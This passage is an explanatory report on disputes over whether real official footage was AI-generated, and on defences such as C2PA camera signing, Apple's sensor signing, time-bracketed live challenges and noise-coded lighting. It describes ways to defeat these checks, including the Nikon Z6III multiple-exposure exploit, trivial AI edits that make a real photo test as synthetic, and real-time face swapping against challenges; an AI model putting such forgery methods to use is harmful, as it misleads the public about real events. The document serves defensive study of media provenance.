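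They also do not mention any flaw in the picture that the doubters pointed to, so people may have doubted it simply because of who posted it. Iran's government had a long record of denial, and one of its embassies had already posted the fake backpack picture. Many people had stopped believing official accounts of the dead. Alimardani and Rigot write that during the attacks of June 2025, some Iranians assumed the authorities were exaggerating or inventing civilian deaths until they saw the consequences themselves.

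That distrust could be dangerous, because Iranians also doubted Israel's warnings to leave areas it was about to bomb. Those warnings were often vague, or arrived at night during a communications blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts circulated at the same time, so people had to guess which messages were real.

The parents of the dead children were among those who had to answer the accusation, though they had no part in the state's earlier lies. This was easy to overlook because the photograph came from the government, so people could easily treat a dispute about it as a dispute with the government.

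### When officials blame AI

On 2 September 2025 Donald Trump posted a video of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean, which he said had killed 11 members of a Venezuelan gang. Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, suggested that the video was AI-generated, saying the explosion looked like a cartoon and citing an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini. Reuters ran the clip through a manipulation detector and found no sign of tampering in what it called an initial check.

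A simpler reason to believe that the strike had happened was that the government that released the video was admitting to killing people, which would be a strange thing to invent. Less than two weeks later, Venezuela's interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, said that the United States had openly confessed to killing 11 people, and denied that they belonged to the gang. By then Venezuela was condemning the strike, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the video was fake.

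On the day Trump announced the strike, reporters asked him about a clip of a black bag dropping from an upper window of the White House. He said it was probably AI-generated, because the building's armoured windows do not open, and added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. His staff had already confirmed that the clip was real, telling journalists that a contractor was doing routine maintenance, so nobody had to wait for a forensic test.

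In an earlier case, Georgia's exiled former president, Mikheil Saakashvili, posted videos in 2021 announcing that he was back in the country on the eve of elections. The MediaCommons commentary reports that senior members of the ruling party called them deepfakes, while viewers examined his face and the backdrop for signs of staging. Police arrested him in Tbilisi on 1 October, confirming that he was in the country.

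A denial that names no particular recording is much harder to check. During the first weeks of the Iran war, Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that "Buildings and Ships that are shown to be on fire are not". He called the images fake news "generated by AI", according to Chopra.

Trump was right about some of the burning buildings and ships, including the USS Abraham Lincoln. An AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa skyscraper in Dubai collapsing had more than 12 million views by the time X attached a Community Note. But taken literally, his statement covers every burning building and ship in a war that both sides fought with missiles, and it cannot be true of all of them. Without knowing which pictures he meant, nobody can say how many were authentic.

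Chopra reports that, at the same time, social media users falsely accused the New York Times of publishing an AI-generated image of a large crowd in Tehran celebrating the new supreme leader. A president's general warning gives such accusers something to cite, whatever he meant by it.

### Macron and the riots of 17 October

Emmanuel Macron's remarks in October 2026 were also general, though they had better support. Protests in France over school conditions and the cost of living turned into riots on 17 October. People livestreamed looting and violence, and film of a crowd throwing stones at police vehicles drew millions of views. One post from Marseille reached 47.8 million views, according to *Macron’s AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article based mainly on news agency reports.

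Four days later, in Doha, Macron accused foreign leaders of exploiting the unrest, which Trump and Netanyahu had both blamed on immigration and Islamism. *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* (Boero, 2026), an article for the French technology site Clubic, quotes Macron on AI images of "scenes that never happened". The Associated Press noted that he did not identify the images or explain how anyone had established that they were false.

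AI-generated images of the riots did circulate. On 27 October, ten days after the riots, Lee and Summers published a set of fact checks, *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, for the Australian news agency AAP. One video, viewed more than six million times on X, showed migrants hanging Palestinian and Jordanian flags on the Eiffel Tower. Meta's identification tool found signatures of AI in the video, the people on the top platform were too large, and a pole at the summit did not match real photographs. AAP had also found that a picture of an elderly couple stripped by rioters and an aerial view of Paris in flames were AI-generated.

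Two other clips were authentic footage with false captions. One showed looters clearing a sports shop, but it was a Nike store in Los Angeles in November 2023. The other supposedly showed stolen goods on sale in French streets, but it showed street vendors in Madrid and had been posted on 12 October, five days before the riots.

Macron's statement was therefore true but vague. He did not call any genuine clip fake, and it is unclear whether he meant to cast doubt on authentic recordings. Popular AI concedes that his vagueness does not show that he was trying to dismiss real footage. The narrower complaint against him is that someone in Marseille who had filmed a real fire could not tell from his words whether he was calling that film fake, and anyone who disliked the film could say that he was.

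### What recurs, and what ended the disputes

The table covers the five disputes above that concerned an identifiable recording and are described in enough detail to compare. It omits the blanket remarks by Trump and Macron because they did not refer to a specific recording.

| Recording | Person absent from public life? | Oddity that doubters cited | Who called it AI | What did most to settle it |
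|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bongo's address | Yes, abroad after a stroke | Few blinks, stiff face, altered speech | A political rival and other critics | Later appearances, above all the live one in August 2019 |
| Phyo Min Thein's confession | Yes, in army detention | Unnatural lips, unfamiliar voice | Many viewers, some of whom knew him | Testimony in court about six months later |
| Minab graves | No | None reported | Opposition accounts abroad | Verification, by unnamed checkers |
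| Boat strike | No | Cartoon-like explosion | Venezuela's communications minister | American admission, which Venezuela later cited |
| White House window | No | Windows that supposedly do not open | Trump | Explanation from his own staff, before he spoke |

A leader's absence matters most when a video is supposed to prove that the person is well or free. Even a real video can't fully prove this, because it shows only one moment and may have been staged. Bongo and Phyo Min Thein both eventually appeared in front of people who did not work for the government that had released the video, and this changed the disputes more than any analysis of the pixels did. Such appearances don't always end a dispute. After Netanyahu appeared before the foreign press, some people went on to argue about his sleeves.

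In all three cases of public disbelief, people distrusted the source, and the authorities had earned some of that distrust. Gabon's government waited more than six weeks to admit that the president had had a stroke. Myanmar's army had overthrown the government and was holding its witness prisoner. An Iranian embassy had posted a fake about the same strike. This record gave doubters good reason to think the authorities might lie, but they were wrong to conclude that the footage was fake. Forensic proof is a weak answer to them because it shows that the file is authentic, while their deeper objection is to the people who released it.

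Visible oddities, which had ordinary explanations such as illness and compression, helped spread doubts about the footage of Bongo and Phyo Min Thein. But people also called the graves photograph fake, although no flaw in it had been reported, so better cameras and sharper copies would help in only some cases.

In almost all of these disputes, the accuser had something to gain. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the accuser acted in bad faith or that the claim is false. Moubamba wanted Bongo's job, but many people without his ambitions also thought the video looked strange. Macron had an obvious interest in blaming foreigners, and the material he complained about was indeed fake.

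The disputes over the White House window and the boat strike were the quickest to resolve, because someone responsible for the scene confirmed the footage and gained little by doing so. Such confirmation takes little work but depends on luck. Anyone responsible for bombing a school is unlikely to volunteer it, and the families at Minab did not have it.

These cases probably over-represent slow and bitter disputes, because journalists and researchers write about the ones that become notorious. A doubted video that its owner clears up in an hour rarely gets an article. Nobody can therefore use these cases to calculate how often authentic footage of officials meets serious disbelief.

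## The case for signing footage at the camera

In most of the disputes described so far, people began gathering proof only after someone had called the footage fake. Supporters of signing at the camera want the proof to exist before any dispute begins. The camera makes a signed record during filming, and anyone who later has to defend the footage can show that record.

The idea of signing footage at the camera is older than generative AI. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that about fifteen years ago WITNESS and a partner group, the Guardian Project, began building their own capture tools because so many people were claiming that real footage from places like Syria was falsified. They wanted every camera to have a "Proof Mode" and discussed it with large technology companies, including Apple in 2016 or 2017, but Gregory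 thinks they were too early.

The industry's version is C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a Japanese article about AI disinformation in Ukraine, traces it to Project Origin, which started about six years ago, and lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Amazon, Meta and Sony among the participants. People first hoped that signatures would help expose fakes. Now that AI video has few visible flaws, the harder and more useful job is to sign real footage.

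A strong argument for signing footage at the camera is that better image generators don't make a signature easier to forge, whereas they weaken visual clues like those Hany Farid looked for in the Gaza aid-site clip. Checking a signature also gives a definite result, while a detector returns a score. In Gregory's words, a signed image "either checks out or it doesn't". Anyone can run the check without trusting a fact-checker or a company. Watermarks often can't be checked this way. Yang (2026) points out in *Asymmetric Optical Image Watermarking* that when one secret key both embeds and detects a mark, outsiders cannot verify the mark and whoever holds the key can forge it.

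Software can also check a signature in seconds, whereas BOOM published its forensic verdict on Netanyahu's café video five days after he posted it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), calls a digital signature on the original file "the only trustable protection" against claims that real media is fake. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so it has an interest in saying this, but most of the study is about how signing can go wrong.

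### One video from camera to viewer

Suppose Netanyahu's aide had filmed the café visit with a camcorder that signs video under C2PA. Sony released the first such camcorder in 2025.

When the aide finishes a shot, software in the camera computes a hash of the picture and sound. It then writes a manifest, the signed record that C2PA attaches to a file. The manifest contains the hash and statements that C2PA calls assertions: that a camera captured the clip, which model it was, and when. The camera signs the manifest with its secret key. If anyone later changes a frame or an assertion, the signature or the hash no longer matches.

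A signature alone shows only that somebody's key signed the clip. A certificate is a short digital document that connects the key to a name. In it, a company called a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to, say, a particular model of Sony camcorder. To establish whether the authority can be trusted, the viewer's software checks a trust list, a published register of authorities and products that have met the standard. C2PA launched a conformance programme in 2025 to decide who goes on its list.

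A clip's date needs separate evidence, because whoever holds the camera can usually set its clock. The camera, or the software that next handles the file, can ask an outside time-stamping service to sign a hash of the signature together with the current time. This trusted timestamp shows that the signature existed by then, but not how much earlier the clip was filmed. It also lets a checker accept the signature after the camera's certificate has expired.

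The published video had a cut between two shots. The prime minister's office could have joined the two signed clips in editing software that supports C2PA and exported a new file with a new hash. The software would have added a second manifest that listed both clips as sources, recorded the join and carried the software's own signature. Viewers who wondered why stains seemed to vanish could then have looked up the cut instead of waiting for a fact-checker to suggest one.

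Young and colleagues describe three tests that a checking tool runs when a viewer opens the file. The tool checks that the file has a signed manifest and that the signer has a valid certificate on a trust list. It then recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If all three tests succeed, the file is exactly the one that the office signed.

Most people, though, would have watched a compressed copy of that file on a social media platform, with a different hash and quite possibly no manifest. The platform can run the three tests when the original file arrives and show viewers the result, or add its own manifest to the compressed copy. If it does neither, the camera's signature never reaches the audience.

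### What a valid signature answers

The table compares a valid signature with the six questions that people may mean when they ask whether a video is real.

| Question | What the signature shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the file unaltered? | Nobody has changed it since the signing | What happened before the signing |
| Who made it? | Which device, software or organisation signed | Who was holding the camera |
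| When? | The signature existed by the time on the trusted timestamp | How much earlier the filming took place |
| Where? | A location, if the signer chose to include one | Whether the location data was right |
| Camera or AI software? | The signing device or program recorded it as camera footage | Whether someone tampered with the device or filmed a screen |
| Is the description honest? | Nothing | All of it |

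Young and colleagues advise people to trust signed content only as far as they trust the signer. Myanmar's army could have signed the video of Phyo Min Thein's confession. A signature would have given viewers less reason to call it a deepfake, but no more reason to believe he was speaking freely.

Who signs the footage matters even more when people distrust the government. If Netanyahu's office had signed the café video with its own certificate, the signature would have shown only that the office released it, which the doubters already believed. A signature from the camera is much better evidence because the camera's manufacturer, not the office, has had the key certified. This holds only if the office cannot make the camera sign something the camera did not film.

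### Sixty combinations, twenty good results

Anybody can strip a manifest from a file, sometimes just by taking a screenshot, but two methods can help recover it. A watermark hidden in the picture can carry a reference number that leads to a copy of the manifest on a server. A fingerprint, also called a soft hash, is a code computed from a coarse version of the picture, so small changes to the picture don't alter it. Software can look up the fingerprint in a database of known files. Unlike an exact hash, a fingerprint can match two different pictures, so a person has to check the result.

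Young and colleagues worked out what happens when a company uses all three methods on the same file. They assumed that the company creates and signs the media in a well-protected data centre and keeps databases that connect each watermark and fingerprint to the right manifest. Attackers or errors may then remove, replace or damage any of the three. The manifest, for example, can be missing, present with a matching hash, or present with the wrong one. The study lists 60 combinations of results but does not present the list as exhaustive.

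Of the 60, 20 give high confidence that the file is the one the company signed and that nobody has changed the manifest. Another 10 give low confidence, and 18 give the lowest level of confidence. In the remaining 12, nobody can say anything about where the file came from.

All 20 good results come from two scenarios. In 16 of them, the manifest is still attached and its hash matches the file, so the watermark and fingerprint make no difference. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or wrong, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. A fingerprint match alone never gives high confidence.

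The 20 good results out of 60 combinations do not imply a one-in-three success rate, because the combinations are not equally likely. According to the study, most files will probably have no provenance information until C2PA is more common. More importantly, every good result needs an exact hash match. The compressed copies that people share in a war would fail that test, even with the watermark intact, because the software cannot distinguish compression from a meaningful change.

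Young and colleagues recommend that checking tools show the public only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic investigators, who know how the methods fail. This is sensible if the worry is that people will trust weak results too much. But most footage would then come back with no result, and viewers may learn to treat that as suspicious, which is a danger for people whose footage nobody could sign.

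### When the owner of the camera may be the forger

The 60 combinations describe a data centre. A camera in somebody's hand is a weaker place to sign.

A data centre's administrators want their signing service to work properly, and outsiders have no access to its machines. The owner of a laptop or camera does have access, and may be the one trying to cheat. On most computers the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes manifests. Hardware protection can stop the owner from copying the secret key, but it is much less effective at stopping an unauthorised program from using the key on the device. A modified program could therefore sign a synthetic video as camera footage, and the video would pass all three of the viewer's tests. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices cannot deliver high-confidence results.

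Secure hardware closes part of this gap. A secure enclave is a protected area of a chip that runs its own code and keeps its own keys, out of reach of the rest of the device. If the enclave both stores the key and writes the manifest, the owner cannot easily insert a false assertion. But an enclave will sign whatever data it receives, so the device must also protect the path by which pictures reach it.

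According to the study, the problem is fairly manageable on phones. Android and iOS can detect whether an owner has broken the system's protections, and can confirm cryptographically that the signing program is unmodified. The problem is especially difficult on PCs. Cameras vary, since expensive news models may have secure chips that cheap ones lack. Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard allows certificates to reflect how secure the signing device is, but when the study appeared, C2PA had not yet decided how to show these differences in security to the public.

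The possible forger of official footage is a government. Young and colleagues expect the most advanced attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints even when companies implement all of them well. A determined sceptic can therefore always argue that a government tampered with the camera. But secretly breaking a manufacturer's secure chip takes experts and time, and the manufacturer might find out, whereas posting an AI video takes minutes. In March, when Netanyahu's office was releasing a new video almost every day, a valid camera signature on each would have made the forgery theory much harder to defend.

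### Apple signs at the sensor

In September 2026 Apple Reference Image, a new feature for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, moved the signature as close to the scene as possible. It is outside the C2PA standard. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA systems for signing a picture only after software has processed it. That delay lets an attacker insert false pixels on the path from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the image before it is signed.

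Each sensor generates its own secret key in the factory and never releases it. When a photographer turns on Reference mode, the camera restarts in a state where it cannot retouch the data. The sensor signs the raw pixels, and the phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom. Apple calls the result a secure digital negative. If the photographer later needs proof, the phone sends the negative to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, process the data just enough to make a viewable picture, and sign that picture. Gregory explains that the signed picture sits beside the ordinary photo, so it still shows anything the photographer removed from the ordinary one.

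All Reference Images carry the same Apple signature, so an outsider cannot tell whether two of them came from the same phone. That matters to someone photographing soldiers. Apple argues that C2PA can expose photographers by tying a picture to a device or a person.

The phone also gets a signed time token every 15 minutes on average before a picture, and another one afterwards, so the two tokens bracket the moment of capture. An internet blackout would lengthen that interval, because the last token might be many hours old and the next would arrive only when the phone reconnected. The tokens might place a photograph of a strike during a three-day blackout only within a period of about three days.

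Sensor signing doesn't stop someone from displaying a synthetic image on a good screen and photographing it, because the sensor will correctly sign the light that reached it. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers on Hacker News and Reddit quickly raised this problem and pointed out that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple runs a private AI model that checks for sensor data inconsistent with its hardware, and the company can revoke all the images from a suspicious sensor. Gregory notes that the paper does not specify whether the model checks for photographed screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* advertises a 3D check meant to tell a real subject from a flat picture on a display.

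For now, the feature works only on photographs, so it could not have helped with any of Netanyahu's videos. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports restrictions at launch in China and the EU. The photographer must also turn the mode on before the event, which someone running from an air strike may not think to do.

### How Nikon's camera signed a flying pug

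Nikon (2025) announced a signing service for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken.

The photographer Adam Horshack had found the flaw in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several frames into one picture. The camera accepted a frame from another Z6III that had no certificate, merged it, and signed the result. Horshack pointed out that he had not broken C2PA's cryptography but had found a way "to circumvent it entirely" with an ordinary camera feature, according to Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III*.

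He then took an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner, converted it to Nikon's raw format, grafted it onto a file from his uncertified camera and ran it through the same mode. The certified camera signed the result as a photo it had taken. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

Nikon suspended the service and, later in September, revoked every certificate it had issued. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains why this was not enough. Cameras that had not reconnected to Nikon's cloud could keep signing. Worse, the available verification tools did not check for revoked certificates unless the user told them to, so by default they still accepted the pug image. When Horshack turned on that check, the tools rejected the image. He thought Nikon had done all it could, and asked the maintainers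 of one widely available tool to make the check automatic. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also attributes the remaining problem to the verification software, which Nikon does not control.

Photographers who had signed real pictures in those weeks lost their proof as well. Nikon told them their credentials were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". If this happened to a camera reporters were using in a war, a government could dismiss all their footage by pointing to the manufacturer's notice. Trusted timestamps might limit the damage where a manufacturer knows when a weakness appeared, since signatures made before then could stand, but they could not have helped here because the flaw was there from the first day.

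### Making a real photograph test as AI

A reversal attack is tampering that makes an authentic file test as synthetic, or a synthetic one test as authentic. An example in the Microsoft study shows that making an authentic file test as synthetic requires no hacking.

The attacker opens a genuine photograph in an ordinary AI editing tool and uses its "fill" or "erase" function to change something trivial, such as a patch of ground in the corner. As the standard requires, the tool signs the file with a manifest that accurately records that AI modified part of the picture. It may also add a watermark. A crude checker that reads only the watermark then labels the picture AI-generated or AI-modified. Somebody who wanted to deny the Minab graves could do this to the foreign minister's photograph in a minute, repost it, and point to the label.

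A trivial edit is subtler than the third leg someone added to an injured man in the photograph from Al Shifa Hospital. A viewer who found the original of that photograph could see what had changed. But a trivially edited picture looks identical to its original, and the misleading evidence is a label that software applied correctly.

Young and colleagues propose that checkers show more of the manifest, including a small copy of the picture before the edit and an outline of the region that AI changed. A viewer who sees the same graves in both pictures, and an outline around a patch of dirt, can decide that the edit is irrelevant. The researchers also want platforms to let people download the complete manifest, so that fact-checkers can compare the pictures when the platform does not show both.

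The remedy works only if the tool records the original properly, the platform keeps the record and the viewer looks at it. Even then, the record shows only that somebody fed a particular picture into the editor, so a sceptic can say that an unsigned original was AI-generated too. For photographers who do sign, the study also suggests a shared store of manifests, where anyone could find the photographer's earlier, dated record and see that the "AI" version came second.

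Some false alarms happen without an attacker. Photo apps may apply small AI touch-ups without the user noticing, and the resulting label can make an honest picture look dubious. A label that reads only "AI" doesn't show whether AI smoothed the sky or generated a corpse.

In the opposite reversal attack, the attacker removes the manifest and watermark from an AI image, takes a screen capture, and signs the capture with a stolen camera certificate. The defence is to record the theft and update the trust lists. The Nikon affair suggests that these updates can take a while to reach the tools people use.

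### Who signs, who strips and what the law requires

By late 2026 buyers had plenty of equipment to choose from. Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon with built-in C2PA support. 小寺 reports that Sony has extended video signing from its first camcorder to some mirrorless and cinema cameras. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony also opened its Camera Verify service to individual photographers in December 2026. According to Sony's page for the service, it handles only still images, so a freelancer who films a strike cannot use it to share proof of the video.

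News organisations have got further with photographs than with video. More of the photographs reaching broadcasters now carry C2PA data, and Sony and Reuters have demonstrated a system that brings live pictures to editors almost immediately. But 小寺 explains that broadcasters want the data to survive "glass to glass", from the camera lens to the viewer's screen, and it often gets lost on the way. Adobe Premiere supports C2PA, but specialist news-editing programs do not, and stations would also need to upgrade their servers and encoders. One job he lists for broadcasters is measuring how many credentials survive their own workflow.

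Social media platforms are probably the weakest part of the system, since most people see war footage there. In a comparison dated February 2026, Young and colleagues looked at how different sites displayed an AI image with Content Credentials. LinkedIn showed the credentials icon automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the uploader chose to add one. Labels that depend on the uploader's honesty do little to stop deliberate deception, and none of these labels shows viewers that a genuine video came from a camera.

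Lawmakers began with AI output rather than cameras. As of January 2026, when the Microsoft study came out, the EU's AI Act was due to require companies offering generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output starting in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first duties under California's AI Transparency Act, which also fall on AI companies, were scheduled for August 2026 too.

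California goes further than the EU rule. From January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it. From 1 January 2028, companies that make cameras, phones and recorders for sale in the state must give users the option of including provenance data. This last duty is the one that would help someone who films a real event, but it covers only devices made from that date on and leaves the choice to the user.

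Young and colleagues warn that the platform rule could mislead viewers. Ordinary photo metadata such as EXIF, which most devices use to record the date and camera details, also follows a widely adopted specification, and anyone can edit it. A platform that displayed it as provenance could help an attacker who changes the date on a photograph of today's bombing to make it look years old. Young and colleagues also object to California's demand that AI companies' marks be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which they consider technically impossible.

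Governments have done little with signing. Some bills would make state agencies attach provenance to everything they publish, but there appears to be no documented case of a government signing its wartime footage and then using the signature to answer a claim that the footage was fake. So nobody knows how the March rumours would have gone if outsiders could have checked a signature on the café video. The technical obstacles are small. A government press office could film with a signing camera, put the signed original on its own website, where no platform would compress it, and link to it from every post.

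## The case for live proof

Even when a camera signs its own footage, a determined doubter can argue that the government that owns the camera may have tampered with it. Supporters of live proof want evidence that holds up even if the owner is dishonest. This requires the official on screen to respond to something nobody could have predicted, and a copy or hash of the recording to leave the official's control before anyone could fake the response.

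The physicist Charles Bennett worked out a careful version of this at IBM long before generative AI. In *Improvements to Time Bracketed Authentication* (2003), he wanted recordings that people could believe even if they trusted neither the camera's manufacturer nor its operator.

### Not before and not after

Time bracketing means showing that a recording was made between two public moments. Bennett based it on two old tricks. A kidnapper photographs a hostage holding today's newspaper, which shows that the photograph is no older than the paper. An inventor posts a sealed description of an invention home, and the postmark shows that the invention existed by that day.

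Either trick alone leaves the forger plenty of time. Someone with today's newspaper can spend a month pasting it into an old photograph, and someone with a postmark may have spent years preparing what is in the envelope. Used together, they leave only the time between the newspaper and the postmark. Bennett's protocol shrinks that interval to seconds:

1. A random beacon, a public source of unpredictable numbers, publishes a new number.
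2. Equipment near the camera uses the number to change the scene. Bennett suggested a projector or laser that throws a pattern over the room. If the person cooperates, the number can instead pick an action from a menu, such as "touch your nose" or "clap your hands".
3. The camera records the result.
4. Every few seconds, software computes a hash of the latest stretch of recording and sends it to a public archive, which publishes it with the time.
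5. The official releases the recording, perhaps much later. Anyone can recompute the hashes, look up the beacon's numbers and check that the patterns or actions match.

Nobody has to guard the recording after step 4, because any change would give it a different hash.

A dishonest beacon operator could leak the numbers in advance, so Bennett recommended combining several beacons run by unconnected organisations. The combined number is unpredictable if at least one operator is honest. The last operator to publish could still look at the others' numbers and choose one that gives the total they want. To prevent this, each operator first publishes a hash of their number and reveals the number a few seconds later. Bennett also wanted several archives, so that one dishonest archivist could not rewrite the record.

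### A ten-second window

Suppose Netanyahu's office had used this protocol in March 2026. It publishes a menu of 32 simple actions and a rule that uses a beacon number to pick three of them. At 14:00:00 the beacons publish a number, and the rule picks "touch your left ear, clap twice, blow soap bubbles". An aide reads these out, and Netanyahu does all three. At 14:00:10 archives in several countries publish the hash of the video of those ten seconds. The office can release the video that evening, and viewers will still know that whoever made it had at most ten seconds to learn the actions and finish the file.

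The menu has to be long. If the number determined only one action from a menu of 32, a forger could prepare 32 fake clips and submit the right one. Three actions in a row give 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 sequences, but at ten seconds each they add up to about 91 hours of video, which a machine that generates video as fast as it plays could produce in under four days. A light pattern carrying 128 random bits is much better, because it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible versions, too many for anyone to prepare.

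The "not after" limit relies on mathematics, because nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. Bennett acknowledged that the "not before" limit relies instead on the assumption that nobody can simulate the beacon's effect on the scene within the window. If somebody could, he wrote, the recording, "while matching all its archived digests, might still be a fake".

### Real-time video in 2026

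That assumption was sensible in 2003 and for many years afterwards. As recently as November 2025, *MotionStream* (Shin, Li and colleagues) described existing tools for directing movement in generated video as taking minutes per clip. The system it introduced responds in under a second.

Several faster systems followed. *AvatarForcing* (2026) and *InteractiveAvatar* (2026) describe talking digital characters, and *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) describes one whose sound and picture come from a single model. *Vidu S2* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a character that follows instructions during the stream, such as to dance or to pick up a new object from a picture the user provides. A companion model replaces the person in a live video with somebody else and keeps the original movements. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that swaps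 only the face.

| System | Date | Measured speed |
|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | November 2025 | Up to 29 frames a second on one graphics processor |
| *AvatarForcing* | March 2026 | 34 milliseconds a frame, or about 29 frames a second |
| *InteractiveAvatar* | June 2026 | First frame about 2.6 seconds after a request |
| *Omni-LiveAvatar* | August 2026 | 22 frames a second, tested for a minute |
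| Zhang and colleagues | September 2026 | 25 to 42 frames a second at 720p |
| Luo and colleagues | October 2026 | 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, stable for up to ten minutes |

Film and television run at 24 to 30 frames a second, so these systems generate video about as fast as people watch it. The delay before the first frame matters more for a ten-second window. In *InteractiveAvatar*, that delay is 2.6 seconds, about 1.6 of which are spent waiting for a language model to produce a spoken reply. A forger who only has to enter three actions from a menu could skip that step, cutting the delay to about a second. The fake Netanyahu could be touching his ear by 14:00:03 and finish well within the window.

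Face swapping looks like the easier route for a forger. An actor of Netanyahu's build sits in a real room, hears the aide, and blows real soap bubbles. To save computing time, Luo and colleagues' method regenerates only the area around the face, so the hands, the bubbles and any pattern of light on the wall would be real. The forger has to fake the light only on the face, and the method is partly designed to preserve the original lighting.

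Bennett's assumption therefore no longer holds for simple gestures, at least against a forger with good equipment. It is less certain how convincing the fakes would be. The developers measured speed and picture quality, but did not try to fool viewers who were comparing a prime minister's ears with old photographs. There also seems to be no published test of these systems against a beacon-controlled light pattern crossing a face, which should be much harder to fake than a nod or a clap.

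Shortening the window would help, but people need a few seconds to hear an instruction and carry it out. A lamp can respond to a beacon almost instantly, so light is a better carrier for the challenge than gestures. Bennett expected a window of a few seconds over the internet, and a shorter one if radio carried the beacon's numbers and the hashes.

### Five fingers and an open press conference

A challenge is an unpredictable request that a person must answer on camera at once. Netanyahu's raised fingers in the café were not a response to one, because the claim about a sixth finger was already days old and he answered it when and where he chose. His aides could have filmed many takes and posted the best. The gesture did address the claim about his hand, but a forger would have had just as long to make the same clip.

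An open press conference comes close to a real challenge without any cryptography. The official doesn't know what reporters will ask, so their questions serve as the beacon. Rival broadcasters transmit the pictures as they film them, so their recordings serve as the archives. Each camera also has its own angle, so a forger would have to generate many views at once, with details such as shadows and clothing matching across all of them. Among the 2026 systems, the closest to this is an experimental feature by Zhang and colleagues that converts a stream into separate left-eye and right-eye views for a virtual-reality headset. That is far short of simulating a dozen cameras spread around a room, and a forger would still have to deal with the witnesses there.

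A press conference by video link, like Netanyahu's on 12 March, is much weaker in this respect, because reporters see only one picture and the official's staff control it. *Moiré Video Authentication* (Qing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was an AI-generated impersonation. Unscripted questions did not help there, because live fakes can answer them.

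Even when reporters are in the room, officials can choose who attends and whom to call on. Doubters also have to believe that the reporters are honest, which the next section discusses.

### Challenge tests for video and phone calls

Researchers have tried to automate challenges for ordinary calls, where no group of witnesses is present. In *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing*, Guo, Wang and Lyu (2022) briefly put a bright shape on the shared screen and looked for its reflection in the other person's eyes. Real eyes showed the shape, but the two live deepfake programs they tested did not reproduce it. They tried the method on two people using Zoom, and otherwise on simulated images. They warned that a forger could predict a fixed shape and draw it in, so the pattern should be random.

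The method suits someone sitting at a laptop better than someone speaking at a podium, because the reflection shrinks quickly with distance from the screen. By the paper's formula, the reflection is about 16 pixels across at 30 centimetres, but with the same screen and camera it would be only about a sixth of a pixel across at three metres.

Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake CAPTCHA*, made the caller perform a task that voice-cloning software did badly, such as humming a particular tune. They argued that a good response must sound realistic, be in the right person's voice, contain the task, and begin within about a second. The voice condition rules out tasks such as clapping, because the attacker can switch off the fake for a moment and clap. With these challenges, their software identified fakes with 91 to 100 percent accuracy, compared with 71 percent for the best existing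 detectors without them.

Most of that work was on sound, with only early results on video, and Yasur and colleagues did not promise that their approach would last. They based their tasks on what the software of the time could not do. Face-animation programs, they noted, made excellent frontal views but could not produce the back of a head. Three years later, Zhang and colleagues were training their system on dance videos.

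### Light that marks every recording

Coded light carries the proof in a room's lighting, so strangers filming there record it without knowing. Bennett had earlier proposed a similar method, in which the speaker's voice controlled the brightness of a lamp so that the picture carried visible traces of the soundtrack. He reported trying it with an ordinary bulb.

At Cornell, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Coded Illumination*, made lamps flicker very slightly in a secret random pattern. Suppose a lamp has normal power l and flicker c(t), and a certain spot in the room reflects a fraction r of its light. The camera records the spot's brightness as

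y(t) = (l + c(t)) × r + n(t),

where n(t) is the noise in every recording. An analyst who knows the flicker multiplies the brightness in each frame by c(t), adds up the results over many frames (typically 450, or 15 seconds of video) and divides by the sum of c(t)². The flicker averages out to zero and is unrelated to the noise, so the steady light and the noise almost cancel and leave r. Repeating this for every pixel produces a picture of the room as that lamp alone would light it. Anything that somebody pasted in later carries no flicker and comes out black.

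The flicker also shows when footage was shot. In one test, Michael and colleagues staged a television interview and then re-edited it so that the guest seemed to favour fake campaign videos. The code showed that the answers had been filmed before the questions.

Researchers tested the method in nine real scenes, including a public event where more than 100 people failed to notice the flicker. The signal survived compression by popular video sites. One suitable lamp cost under $50 before some modification. The standard analysis failed in bright sunlight, but a version that focused on shaded patches recovered the signal. Constant movement and dark surfaces also cause problems.

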